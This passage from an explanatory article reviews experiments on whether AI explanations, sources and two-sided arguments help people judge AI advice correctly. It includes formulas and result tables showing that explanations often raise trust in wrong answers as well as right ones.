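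| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery is −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but the experiment isn't good evidence of one.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of the fault but still followed the model too often. Investigator agents similarly often failed to use good evidence from their tools.

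### Following the AI more or judging it better

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without making them any better at spotting errors. When a person either follows the AI's advice or overrides it,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is how often the person follows correct advice, and o is how often they override wrong advice. If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often by d percentage points, a rises by d and o falls by d, and accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, people who follow it 10 points more often gain 5 points of accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, they gain nothing.

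Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found very nearly this pattern. They had 240 people judge the asking prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. With advice alone, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With both additions, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

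| AI's accuracy | People with advice alone | People with both additions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 55.8% | 56.4% | +0.6 points |
| 25% (hypothetical) | 49.8% | 45.9% | −3.9 points |

The hypothetical rows assume that people would behave the same way with a worse AI. They might behave differently if they discovered how bad it was, but in a case like the biased pneumonia model, they may not discover it.

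Written explanations on their own raised accuracy by about 3 points, mostly because people followed correct advice more often. The share of errors they caught hardly changed. Even the best group did worse than someone who always followed the AI, because participants overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

### Experiments with language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for nearly any answer, which might make its explanations more helpful or more misleading than a heatmap. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no style questions with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, which gave supporting details but did not necessarily describe how a model reached the answer, and some came with links to sources.

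| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The accuracy column averages the results for right and wrong answers. When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. On these questions, sources alone improved accuracy more than explanations did.

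Marusich and colleagues asked 320 participants to predict either people's incomes from census data or whether students would pass a course. Each participant saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups. People followed the model significantly more with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and they slowed people down.

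These results mostly extend an older finding to a new kind of explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models and didn't expect very different results, though they haven't repeated the experiment.

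### Why wrong answers gain trust too

Over-reliance, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it, means accepting incorrect output from an AI system or leaving a decision to the system when one shouldn't. An explanation protects against this only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and it writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Then

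odds of being right after a convincing explanation = (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 3.2

which is a probability of 76%. A careful reader's trust should rise by one point. Most readers' trust rises by more.

Kim and colleagues' data are close to the worst case, in which explanations make wrong answers seem as well justified as right ones. When answers came with explanations, participants rated their justification on a scale from 1 to 7 at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without explanations, both ratings were below 3.

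Part of the problem is that people may not engage deeply with explanations. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that people go by fluency or signs of expertise instead, and that some trust a system more simply because it offers explanations. Mishra and colleagues add that an account of how the AI reached its advice gives the reader no new evidence about the case. For example, someone who reads that the AI considered a car's mileage and paint condition still doesn't know what the car is worth. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked became less likely to notice its large errors, possibly because they were studying the model instead of the case.

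People also treat agreement between an AI's assessments as confirmation that the AI is right. In the car experiment, the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments of the photographs and the details agreed. When participants could see that the two agreed, they caught only 25.0% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

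### Designs that have reduced over-reliance

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people judge answers by giving them something to check. When shown sources, participants agreed less with wrong answers and more with right ones, and 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The links were also all real and relevant, which people can't count on outside an experiment.

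People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out at about half. Only three questions had such explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Designers can have software flag contradictions, but it would miss false explanations that are consistent.

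Another design presents arguments on both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers (approximate) | Accuracy |
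|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read two-sided explanations were no more accurate than people who read the full reasoning text. That makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. Two-sided explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, which is a sensible trade if accepting a wrong answer is the worse error. With 25 people in each group, even the gain of 6.6 points over no explanation could be due to chance.

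Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. *PaperTrail* (2026) similarly reports, from its survey of earlier studies, that highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance, but often took people longer and didn't reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model. Simple disclaimers that stay on the screen did better than these methods.

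### Whether the explanation suited the task

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that many of these experiments used the wrong kind of explanation. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs to know why a shadow suggests pneumonia rather than heart failure. On this view, a fair test would use an explanation suited to the decision the person has to make.

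*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the reply. It begins with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy. A second experiment with 100 people found no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and showing it with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities.

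Then Cohen and colleagues turned to verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time:

| What came with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
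| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the language model's explanations were more likely to follow good advice and to recover from bad advice. They outperformed the AI, which scored 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors. No group had outperformed the AI on the car prices.

Explanations may have suited the LSAT questions because those questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Someone who reads that skin contains more water than lungs has to trust the claim or look it up. This is a likelier reason than the LSAT task being verbal, since Kim and colleagues' questions were verbal too, and explanations increased agreement with wrong answers there. It remains a guess, because the groups were small and Cohen and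 colleagues used different AI models for the two tasks.

Other successes fit this pattern reasonably well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with two tasks, one using tables and the other text. Of the explanations tested, only similar past examples improved people's performance on either task. Highlighting important features didn't. Examples give people evidence they can compare with the case. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, explanations of incorrect predictions sometimes helped readers who had also been wrong reach the correct answer.

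Some studies that report benefits from explanations can't show whether explanations help people judge AI advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that made them follow the AI more would have improved their accuracy.

The reply also becomes impossible to refute if people decide which explanation suited a task after seeing the results. Mishra and colleagues predicted in advance that showing people a conflict between the photographs and the technical details would help them catch the AI's errors. That sounds like a good match between explanation and decision, yet showing the conflict made no difference. So matching can work, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which matches will.

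### What people can do with an explanation

Besides supporting accuracy, an explanation can be actionable, meaning it helps someone do something. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. They identified 12 kinds of information that participants wanted and 60 actions participants would take with it.

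Most of these actions were mental. The researchers counted 2,190 instances of these, such as comparing options or revising expectations, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. Participants wanted to know how different inputs would change the outcome, which a counterfactual explanation shows. But they also wanted many things that no analysis of a model could supply: clinical guidelines, other users' experiences, the credentials of the people who built the system, and somewhere to get help. One doctor wanted a reply to a medical question within 20 minutes. A teacher who heard that a model was 95% accurate asked, "what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?"

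This is useful evidence about what professionals want, but they were describing what they would do with a mock-up whose buttons didn't work. Mansi and colleagues didn't interview the patients or students the decisions would affect.

For those people, acting on a decision and contesting it can require different information. A counterfactual explanation can tell a rejected borrower how to get the loan next time. To contest the refusal, she needs to find something wrong with it, such as an income figure that the bank recorded incorrectly, and she needs someone with the power to change it. Then

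share of wrong decisions corrected = P(the person challenges it) × P(the challenge succeeds)

A persuasive explanation could make appeals more likely to succeed but reduce the number of people who appeal. Suppose 20% of wrongly refused borrowers appeal when they get no reasons, and 30% of those appeals succeed, so the bank corrects 6% of its wrong refusals. If explanations raise the success rate to 50% but convince many borrowers that the refusal was fair, so that only 10% appeal, the bank corrects 5%.

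Those numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation. But people presumably care more about a refused loan than about a trivia question, and a borrower who spots a false income figure has a stronger reason to appeal. None of the experiments described here tested which effect is larger. To do that, researchers would need to give people a mixture of right and wrong decisions, let them appeal to an independent reviewer, and count how many wrong decisions the reviewer reversed.
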